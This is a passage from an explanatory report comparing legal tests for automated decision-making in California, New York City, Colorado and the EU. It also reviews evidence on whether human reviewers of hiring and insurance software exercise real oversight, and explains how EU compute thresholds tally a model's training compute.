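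The rules also have two limits that don't depend on how much the software did. They apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law. According to Zweifel-Keegan, these are businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A covered business must normally let people opt out of ADMT or appeal to a human. It doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess ability for a hiring or admission decision and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

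### "Substantially assist or replace"

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, when employers use it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. Employers that use such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates.

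The city's rules define "substantially assist" by how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. The output qualifies if the employer relies on it alone, weights it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a human's conclusion. A tool can therefore be regulated even when a recruiter takes a full part in the decision, unlike in California.

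A small change in the weights can also remove the duty to audit. An employer that gives the software's score 34% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 33% each, needs an audit. If it moves to equal thirds, no criterion outweighs the others and it no longer needs one, although almost every candidate would get the same result. Many recruiters do not use explicit weights, so employers can often decide for themselves that the law does not apply to them, and few have published audits.

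### "Materially influence"

Colorado, like California, narrowed its test before anyone had to comply with it. Its AI Act of 2024 covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. To count as a substantial factor, an output only had to come from an AI system, help in making the decision and be "capable of altering" the outcome. The legislature postponed the Act and then replaced it in May 2026.

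The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers ADMT that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how somebody makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* calls this a higher bar than the 2024 test, though it is still much lower than California's. The act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

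The difference between "capable of altering" and "affects" matters when a human would have reached the same result anyway. Suppose a landlord sees that software gave an applicant a poor score, then rejects her because she has dogs and the building does not allow them. The 2024 test would probably have covered the score because it could have altered the outcome, but the score did not affect the outcome, as the 2026 test requires. Applying the 2026 test requires knowing what the landlord would have done without the score, and only the landlord can say.

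The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, proposes a presumption that an output such as a rank or score materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it or it screened what the decision-maker saw, and it was consistent with the outcome. The deployer, which holds the records, would then have the burden of presenting evidence to the contrary.

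The notice gave the public two definitions of "de minimis" to choose between. Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis if it had "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact", and it did not become de minimis just because other factors were more important. Under Standard 2, a factor was de minimis if it was "not a substantial factor", which could happen when independent factors played "a significantly larger role". The law firm Fisher Phillips predicted in its commentary, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, that the choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

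The Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* include an example that the standards could treat differently. An employer tells a rejected candidate that it weighted an automated score equally with the scores of the employees who interviewed her. If three employees interviewed her, the automated score made up a quarter of the result. Standard 1 would cover the tool because a quarter is not trivial. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the automated score was de minimis because the interviewers together had three times as much weight. Standard 2 could therefore exempt a use that the Department gave as an example of one needing disclosure. New York's test would not cover the tool, because its score had no more weight than any one interviewer's.

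### The October draft and the objections

On 6 October 2026 the Department issued an interim draft that adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. It held a public hearing on 26 October. The Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, expected the final version only shortly before that date. The October draft therefore shows the Department's position at the hearing, but the wording employers will have to follow may differ.

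Business groups had lobbied for Standard 2. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued in September that Standard 1 could catch almost any output that a reviewer happened to agree with. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, backed Standard 2 in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), but asked the Department to weaken it by treating a factor as potentially de minimis if other factors played "a significant role" instead of a significantly larger one. If a software score counted for 60% of a decision and an interview for 40%, the interview would surely be significant, so the employer could call the software score trivial.

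Crenshaw, who wrote for the Chamber, welcomed the choice of Standard 2 but wanted to strike "consistent with the outcome" from the presumption. He argued that the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same result as the software, so it "penalizes accuracy" and discourages companies from using human reviewers. The objection is partly right. If a careful recruiter and a good tool agree on 90 applicants out of 100, the presumption covers all 90, and the employer has to show in each case that the recruiter decided independently. But a recruiter who approved all the tool's results unread would agree with it on all 100, and a rejected applicant cannot tell which kind of recruiter handled her application. Removing agreement from the test would leave her to prove how the recruiter decided, which she cannot see. The October draft also gives employers several ways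 to rebut the presumption, including evidence of a consistently applied cut-off or of an independent review of substantial information.

Other complaints concerned scope and timing. CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from a technology industry association, objected that Colorado's threshold was far below California's and asked for a tighter one. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October hearing criticised the short time for implementation and possible conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, and SIFMA asked for enforcement to start in 2028. Crenshaw reports that the Department replied that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and points out that this statement is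 not binding.

Consumer groups accepted the Act's definition of "materially influence" but feared that companies would find ways around it. In July, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), which the children's advocacy group Fairplay also signed, asked the Department to clarify that a human "rubber stamp" at the end of a process does not exempt it. The groups also wanted a broader list of consequential decisions, including layoff rankings and students' placement in advanced courses. They noted that the legislature had already eased the law considerably for businesses. After the October hearing, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but said many of them would still let companies avoid responsibility for harm.

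The draft rules leave less room for rubber-stamping than EPIC feared, because merely approving an output is consistent with that output and so triggers the presumption. Standard 2 is the weaker point, because a company can keep its software's score and add enough other material to make the score look small by comparison. The phrase "significantly larger" doesn't specify a figure that either side could cite.

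### Human review as a remedy

In the EU, the UK and California, a decision falls outside the rules if humans are sufficiently involved. Colorado also uses human review as a remedy. When a covered decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the software's role within thirty days and, if the person requests it, offer "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable.

The Act requires this review to be done by a trained reviewer with authority to override. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, understand the software's purpose and limits, and not default to its output. The August draft rules added that the reviewer had to be independent of the original decision-maker whenever feasible, that management could not steer her, and that ADMT could not assist her. Crenshaw complained that the draft rules are stricter than the Act, but his account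 of the Act included only the training and the authority to override.

Under the same rules, a much less thorough review was enough in some cases. In one example, a shop's software turns a customer down for a store credit card at the checkout because her credit score is too low. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the score was below the limit, but need not look at the underlying evidence. The Department defines a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome. This review qualifies because only a malfunction could have changed the outcome here.

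### Narrow and preparatory tasks in the EU AI Act

Unlike the tests above, which apply to decisions, the EU AI Act applies to systems. It lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including software to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, but excludes systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", a phrase close to Colorado's. A system can qualify for this exclusion if it performs a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates, or a "preparatory task" for a human assessment, such as translating or indexing files. It can also qualify if it improves the result of work a human has already completed, or if it detects departures from earlier patterns of decision without replacing the human's assessment.

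Despite the exclusion, a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, however minor its part in the decision. Developers therefore cannot exclude a ranking tool by arguing that it only does preparatory work for the recruiter, because ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling. Developers decide whether their systems qualify for the exclusion and must document their reasons. The duties for the listed uses were postponed and now start in December 2027.

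### Four hundred applicants

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 40. All the current tests cover this case, because no human looked at the other 360 applications. Article 22's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. A human chose to stop at 40, but she did so before she knew who would be on the list, and the software alone determined which applicants fell below the cutoff.

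If the recruiter reads all 400 applications, with the software's rank shown beside each, the tests begin to give different results. If she makes up her own mind, she is meaningfully involved under the UK's test and satisfies all of California's conditions. In New York, the answer depends on whether the rank outweighs every other criterion. Colorado presumes that the rank influenced each decision that matches it, unless the employer shows otherwise.

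In the last version, the software doesn't rank anyone. It writes a summary of each application, and the recruiter decides from the 400 summaries.

| Test | Ranks 400; recruiter reads the top 40 | Ranks 400; recruiter reads them all | Summarises 400; recruiter reads the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Covered for the 360 | Only if she draws strongly on the rank | Probably not |
| UK, 2025 | Covered for the 360 | Not if her part is meaningful | Probably not |
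| California | Covered for the 360 | No | Doubtful, because she has not seen the applications |
| New York City | Covered | Only if the rank outweighs every other criterion | Probably not, because a summary is not a score or recommendation |
| Colorado, 2026 | Covered | Presumed where she agrees with the rank | No, if the tool only summarises |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Covered | Covered if she uses the rank | Probably covered |
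| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Probably a preparatory task |

In the first version, the tests also treat applicants differently. Under Colorado's rules, the applicant ranked 41st gets an explanation and can ask for a human review. The applicant ranked 40th gets a human reader from the start. If the recruiter rejects him, he probably has no right to a review, because the software had in effect recommended him and the presumption does not apply. The extra work for the employer depends on how many of the 360 use their rights. If one in ten asked for a review, the recruiter would have 36 more applications to read, nearly as many as she read at first. SIFMA wants companies to be able to refuse reviews of high-volume decisions, such as job rejections, where reviewing them is commercially unreasonable, as long as they state the criteria that led to the rejection.

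SIFMA also argues that using software to pick out cases for human review should not count as influencing the human's decision. That is reasonable for a bank whose software approves most applications and sends the doubtful ones to a clerk, because everyone the software picks out gets a human decision. But in the recruiter's case, the people who lose out are those the software does not pick for review, and the August notice specifically covered outputs that screen what a decision-maker sees.

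The tests cannot be strictly ranked from widest to narrowest, as summaries of job applications show. Colorado's Act, the widest in force from January, excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. California's narrower rules have no such exclusion for summaries and require the human to analyse other relevant information as well as the output. A recruiter who never opens the applications has arguably not met that requirement, so a decision based on a summary that Colorado exempts could count as automated in California.

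Whether Colorado exempts a summary depends on its content. "Eleven years as a nurse, licensed in Colorado" only restates facts from the application. "Strong communicator, possibly overqualified" is harder to exempt, because the proposed rules treat any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, as they do scores and rankings. Language models readily write such phrases unless told not to.

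A purely factual summary can still determine the outcome. If the software leaves out an applicant's nursing licence, the recruiter will reject her for not having one. She would have no rights under Colorado's Act, but an applicant whom a ranking tool placed 41st would. The EU's labelling rules, by contrast, do require a hidden mark on a summary.

The same program can also move between the columns as its use changes. A recruiter who has a chatbot summarise the applications may then ask it which ten candidates are best, and its answer is a recommendation. EPIC asked the Department to state that the law covers a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT when someone uses it to produce a score or prediction for a decision. Under the Act, coverage depends partly on the chatbot's provider, because the Act excludes chatbots that give people information or recommendations if nobody markets, configures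 or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit such use. A recruiter who ignores the terms might argue that the exclusion protects her too, though asking for the ten best candidates arguably shows that she intended the chatbot for that use.

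## What a human reviewer changes in practice

If a recruiter reads every application, several of these laws can stop applying to her employer, even if she sees the software's rank beside each one. Whether her review protects applicants depends on how she uses the rank, which outsiders can rarely see.

### Employers who classify themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 largely leaves employers to judge whether their own hiring software needs a bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would, spending up to thirty minutes on each. They did this in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted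 the notice that tells applicants about the software.

A missing audit does not prove a breach, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have correctly concluded that the law doesn't cover how it uses one. But the employer may also be in breach, for example because it had never heard of the law or kept its audit private. The researchers call this "null compliance", and it means they can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

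Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. Some companies assured applicants on their careers pages that they did not rely solely on software, but the law still applies if the score carries the most weight.

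Employers also have a reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year, while a published audit could help someone sue for discrimination. The audits report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably give too favourable a picture. As of November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) knew of only 44 public audit reports.

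The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants can't easily complain about a tool they were never told about. The New York State Comptroller audited this system and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

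The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. All 32 had published audits, so the comparison shows how well the department checked audits but doesn't cover employers that had decided the law didn't apply to them. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had received few complaints and rarely looked for breaches itself. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to create a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about.

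Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their hiring tools. An investigator would learn from such lists which employers use software, but not how much weight their recruiters give it.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Journalists obtained internal documents showing what human review amounted to at the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Cigna used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses that Cigna accepts for the treatment. If the diagnosis is on the list, the system approves payment automatically. Otherwise, a doctor can sign the denial in a batch with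 many others.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year without looking at the patients' records, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. At that speed, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes per claim.

These doctors had the authority and training to reach a different result, but not the time or information. Cigna replied that the system pays most doctors' bills faster and frees its own doctors for complex cases, and that patients who use providers in its network should not pay extra because of a denial. In court it called the reporting "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The argument about speed has some merit, since a doctor may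 have little to add when a treatment clearly doesn't fit the diagnosis. But a doctor who doesn't open the patient's record could miss a second condition that justifies the treatment.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let them pursue a claim that the company had breached its fiduciary duty to run health plans in the members' interest, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025). Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed* reports that he dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims.

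The dismissal of those three plaintiffs points to a wider problem. Patients who receive a denial cannot see whether software or a doctor produced it, and New York job applicants face the same difficulty. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in several lawsuits have denied using an algorithm on the plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be difficult. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" at all. A law that applied only to machine learning might well miss a system that checks two codes against a list, no matter how little the doctors reviewed.

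By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case, and lawyers were still questioning witnesses, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The existing schedule sets the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. The 2025 ruling decided only that part of the patients' case was plausible, so it did not settle whether signing a denial after 1.2 seconds counts as a review.

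### What reviewers do in experiments

Cigna's doctors had almost no time, so their case can't show how well people review software when they have a fair chance, but experiments can. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe one of the largest, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to.

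The applicants were real people who had earlier done a set of sums or played a game in which they could repay a loan. The professionals earned more if the applicants they picked had done well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

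Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to favour men and discriminate against Italian applicants. Despite the warning, they followed the discriminatory advice no less than the fair advice.

The reviewers did not follow either AI blindly. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Their frequent overruling did not correct the AI's bias, and across the group the advice still shifted choices enough to change which gender came out ahead.

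A University of Washington experiment found that people tended to follow biased AI advice when choosing job candidates. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 participants to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Names and memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, hinted at each candidate's race. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was. *No Thoughts Just AI* reports that participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

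The four candidates were equally qualified, so any three of them made a reasonable shortlist. The discrimination was visible only in the pattern across many shortlists. A conscientious recruiter who checks one shortlist at a time could therefore approve each for good reasons and still pass on the software's bias.

Medical cases usually have a right answer, so researchers can count errors directly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice, even though all 44 had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

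None of these experiments used a 2026 model. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but that can make people worse at noticing the remaining ones. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and gave some of them recommendations from a better or worse AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse AI.

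### Green's argument and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require such oversight. He argues from experimental evidence that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as telling bad recommendations from good ones and overruling only the bad ones. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable tool on the grounds that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when the tool goes wrong.

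Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes, so an untested safeguard would no longer count in the tool's favour. The public would then review the agency's justification.

One reply is that review fails when organisations do it badly, and works if reviewers have authority, information, enough time and a record of how often they reverse the software. Several laws on automated decisions take this view when they specify what a reviewer must know and be able to do. There is evidence for this view. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect see a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova,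 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval.

The experiments support some of these conditions better than others. Authority is not enough, since the European professionals and the Washington participants could choose whomever they liked. Time seems to matter, judging by Cigna's 1.2 seconds, but more of it does not help much if people use it to look at the software's advice instead of the case. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had time, but those with the better AI used less of it.

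The type of information reviewers have seems to matter most. The Allegheny staff had the caller's account and the county's records, which gave them a basis for doubting a score. The European professionals had information about the AI, including which characteristics it favoured, but its bias still affected their choices. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. An applicant's full file may therefore help a recruiter more than an explanation of the software's score.

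There is little evidence on whether recording reversals helps reviewers. In follow-up interviews and workshops, thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study discussed their experience. Participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well, and they wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. Feedback might help them, but none of these experiments tested a system that records reversals and tells reviewers which ones were right.

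Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too general, because the Allegheny staff did so to some extent. But his remedy doesn't depend on that claim. If review works in some settings and fails in others that look similar on paper, an employer can't show that its reviewers catch errors just by listing their powers. The article in The Parliament Magazine accepts that oversight can work and similarly concludes that the law should require tests of it.

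### How a regulator can tell whether review is real

Most checks test whether a reviewer could have done the job. Under EU data protection guidelines, organisations should record how much humans are involved in a decision and at what stage. New York's department has agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of hiring tools and reviews of system documents, and the Amsterdam appeal court expected Uber to show what qualified its staff. Timing data is harder to explain away. A logged time of 1.2 seconds per claim rules out careful reading, although a logged time of five minutes may only mean that someone left the file open.

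Regulators can also ask how often reviewers overrule the software. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warns in its AI guidance that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition matters because a low reversal rate alone proves little.

Suppose software at each of three insurers proposes 1,000 denials, and a doctor reviews them all. Let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong denials the doctor reverses, and *f* the share of correct denials the doctor reverses. The reversal rate is then *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

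| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials the software proposes | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong denials the doctor reverses | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Correct denials the doctor reverses | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Reversal rate | 1.8% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2 | 182 | 108 |

Insurer A has good software and a doctor who catches 90% of its errors, while insurer B has bad software and a doctor who catches 9%. The two insurers have the same reversal rate, but 182 of B's patients wrongly lose their cover, compared with two of A's. A regulator that looked for a high reversal rate would prefer insurer C, whose doctor often overrules the software, but usually when the software is right. If regulators punished low reversal rates, insurers could raise theirs by reversing a few denials at random.

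To tell A from B, the regulator needs to know *e* or *c* separately. It could have independent doctors re-examine a random 100 of the denials each insurer's doctor upheld. They should find about 19 errors at B and usually none at A. At C they should find only about one, so they would also need to check a sample of the reversals, about nine in ten of which would be mistakes. Alternatively, each insurer could slip 50 denials it knows to be wrong into its doctor's normal workload. A's doctor should catch about 45 of them and B's only four or five.

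Appeals provide a weaker version of this check because the people who appeal are not a random sample. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, wrote to Cigna about a set of denials of advance approval, about 80% of which were overturned. She suggested that if the figures reflected appeals in Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx was making policyholders pay for care that their plans should cover. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients who are denied coverage appeal, and 40 win. The success rate on appeal is 80%, but the insurer has reversed only 4% of its denials. Those who appealed may have had the strongest cases, or many of the other 950 may have had equally good cases and given up.

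Hiring is harder to check than insurance because competent recruiters can reasonably disagree about an applicant, so there may be no right answer to compare with the decision. A regulator can instead compare how often applicants from each group are selected when the software and the recruiter work together. New York's audits calculate these rates for the tool. The European and Washington experiments suggest that the rates after human review need checking too, because reviewers changed many individual choices or approved reasonable ones, and the final decisions were still biased.

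## How compute thresholds count a model's training

Compute thresholds classify AI models by their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them, whereas rules on labels and automated decisions classify articles, pictures and choices about people.

Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Outsiders can check the estimate against the developer's hardware without learning its trade secrets. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold mostly affects companies with a lot of money. Models trained with more compute have also generally been better at predicting the next word in a text,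 which is how language models do most of their learning.

The connection is weaker for individual skills and weaker still for danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It recommends using compute to identify models for closer scrutiny, not to make high-stakes decisions such as whether a model is safe enough.

### Two ways to estimate compute

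The usual estimate for a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the model's training. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

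Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. Some models have a trillion parameters but use only 200 billion of them for any one token. The estimate for such a model trained on the same number of tokens would be the same, because *N* includes only the parameters in use.

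The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For language models, that share is typically between 20% and 60%. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 69 days to train the example model.

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average where developers had published enough information to use both. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, without breaking the estimation rules.

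Most developers publish neither *N* nor *D*, so outsiders have to guess them. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of four. An outsider could then place the example model anywhere from 6 × 10^24 to 9.6 × 10^25, from below the EU threshold to just under the American one.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, looks for undisclosed models above 10^25 partly by their test scores. If a model scores as well as one known to be above the threshold, the group examines it as a candidate. This reverses the law's reasoning, which uses compute to infer capability, and could easily mislead when a model does well with little compute.

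The number of models above a threshold is therefore uncertain too. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007.

### The two lines in the EU

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A small developer might struggle to apply that standard. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

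The Commission chose 10^23 floating-point operations because developers use roughly that many to train a model with a billion parameters, a size that the Act's preamble associates with generality. Its draft had used 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models it had looked at were non-commercial research projects and not representative.

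Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how much data it was trained on as well as its size. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations and falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 operations and exceeds it.

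The threshold of 10^23 operations is also only an indication, and the definition prevails where the two conflict. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 operations, while an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be one. Developers of general-purpose models must normally document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

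The higher threshold, 10^25, is set in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts.

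A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The developer cannot cite its safeguards as evidence, because the Commission assesses what the model could do without them. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that rises over time, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations should become easier to exempt as others improve, but its developer still has to apply.

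These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### What goes into the total

The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute. For this purpose, the Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through every later round of training by the same developer, so a company cannot restart the count by renaming an updated version.

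Training after the main run used to add little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1% to the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after the main run. If a model's main run took 9 × 10^24 operations and made up 80% of the total, the total would be 1.125 × 10^25, so the later training would put the model over the 10^25 threshold.

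The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model wrote, is the hardest part to classify. If the data is private, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the results, none of its compute counts.

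An invented developer's accounts show how the rules combine.

| Work | Operations | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, most of it discarded | 2 × 10^24 | Yes, all of it |
| Safety tests of the finished model | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| Research experiments that taught the staff better methods | 4 × 10^24 | No |
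| Training the older model that wrote the synthetic data | 3 × 10^25 | No |

The three items that count add up to 1.05 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. All the work together used more than four times as much compute. The counted total also depends on whether the developer publishes its synthetic data, because the Commission does not count compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Publishing the data would lower the total to 8.5 × 10^24, below the threshold, without changing the model. The Commission made this exception because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic data from other public data, but that reason hardly applies to a company that generated the data itself.

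Synthetic data counts only towards the higher line. For the 10^23 line, the Commission includes only compute that directly changes the model's parameters.

Erben and colleagues would have left reusable synthetic data out of the count altogether. They argue that any developer could train on it, so it is not specific to one model, and that an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote it. But they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

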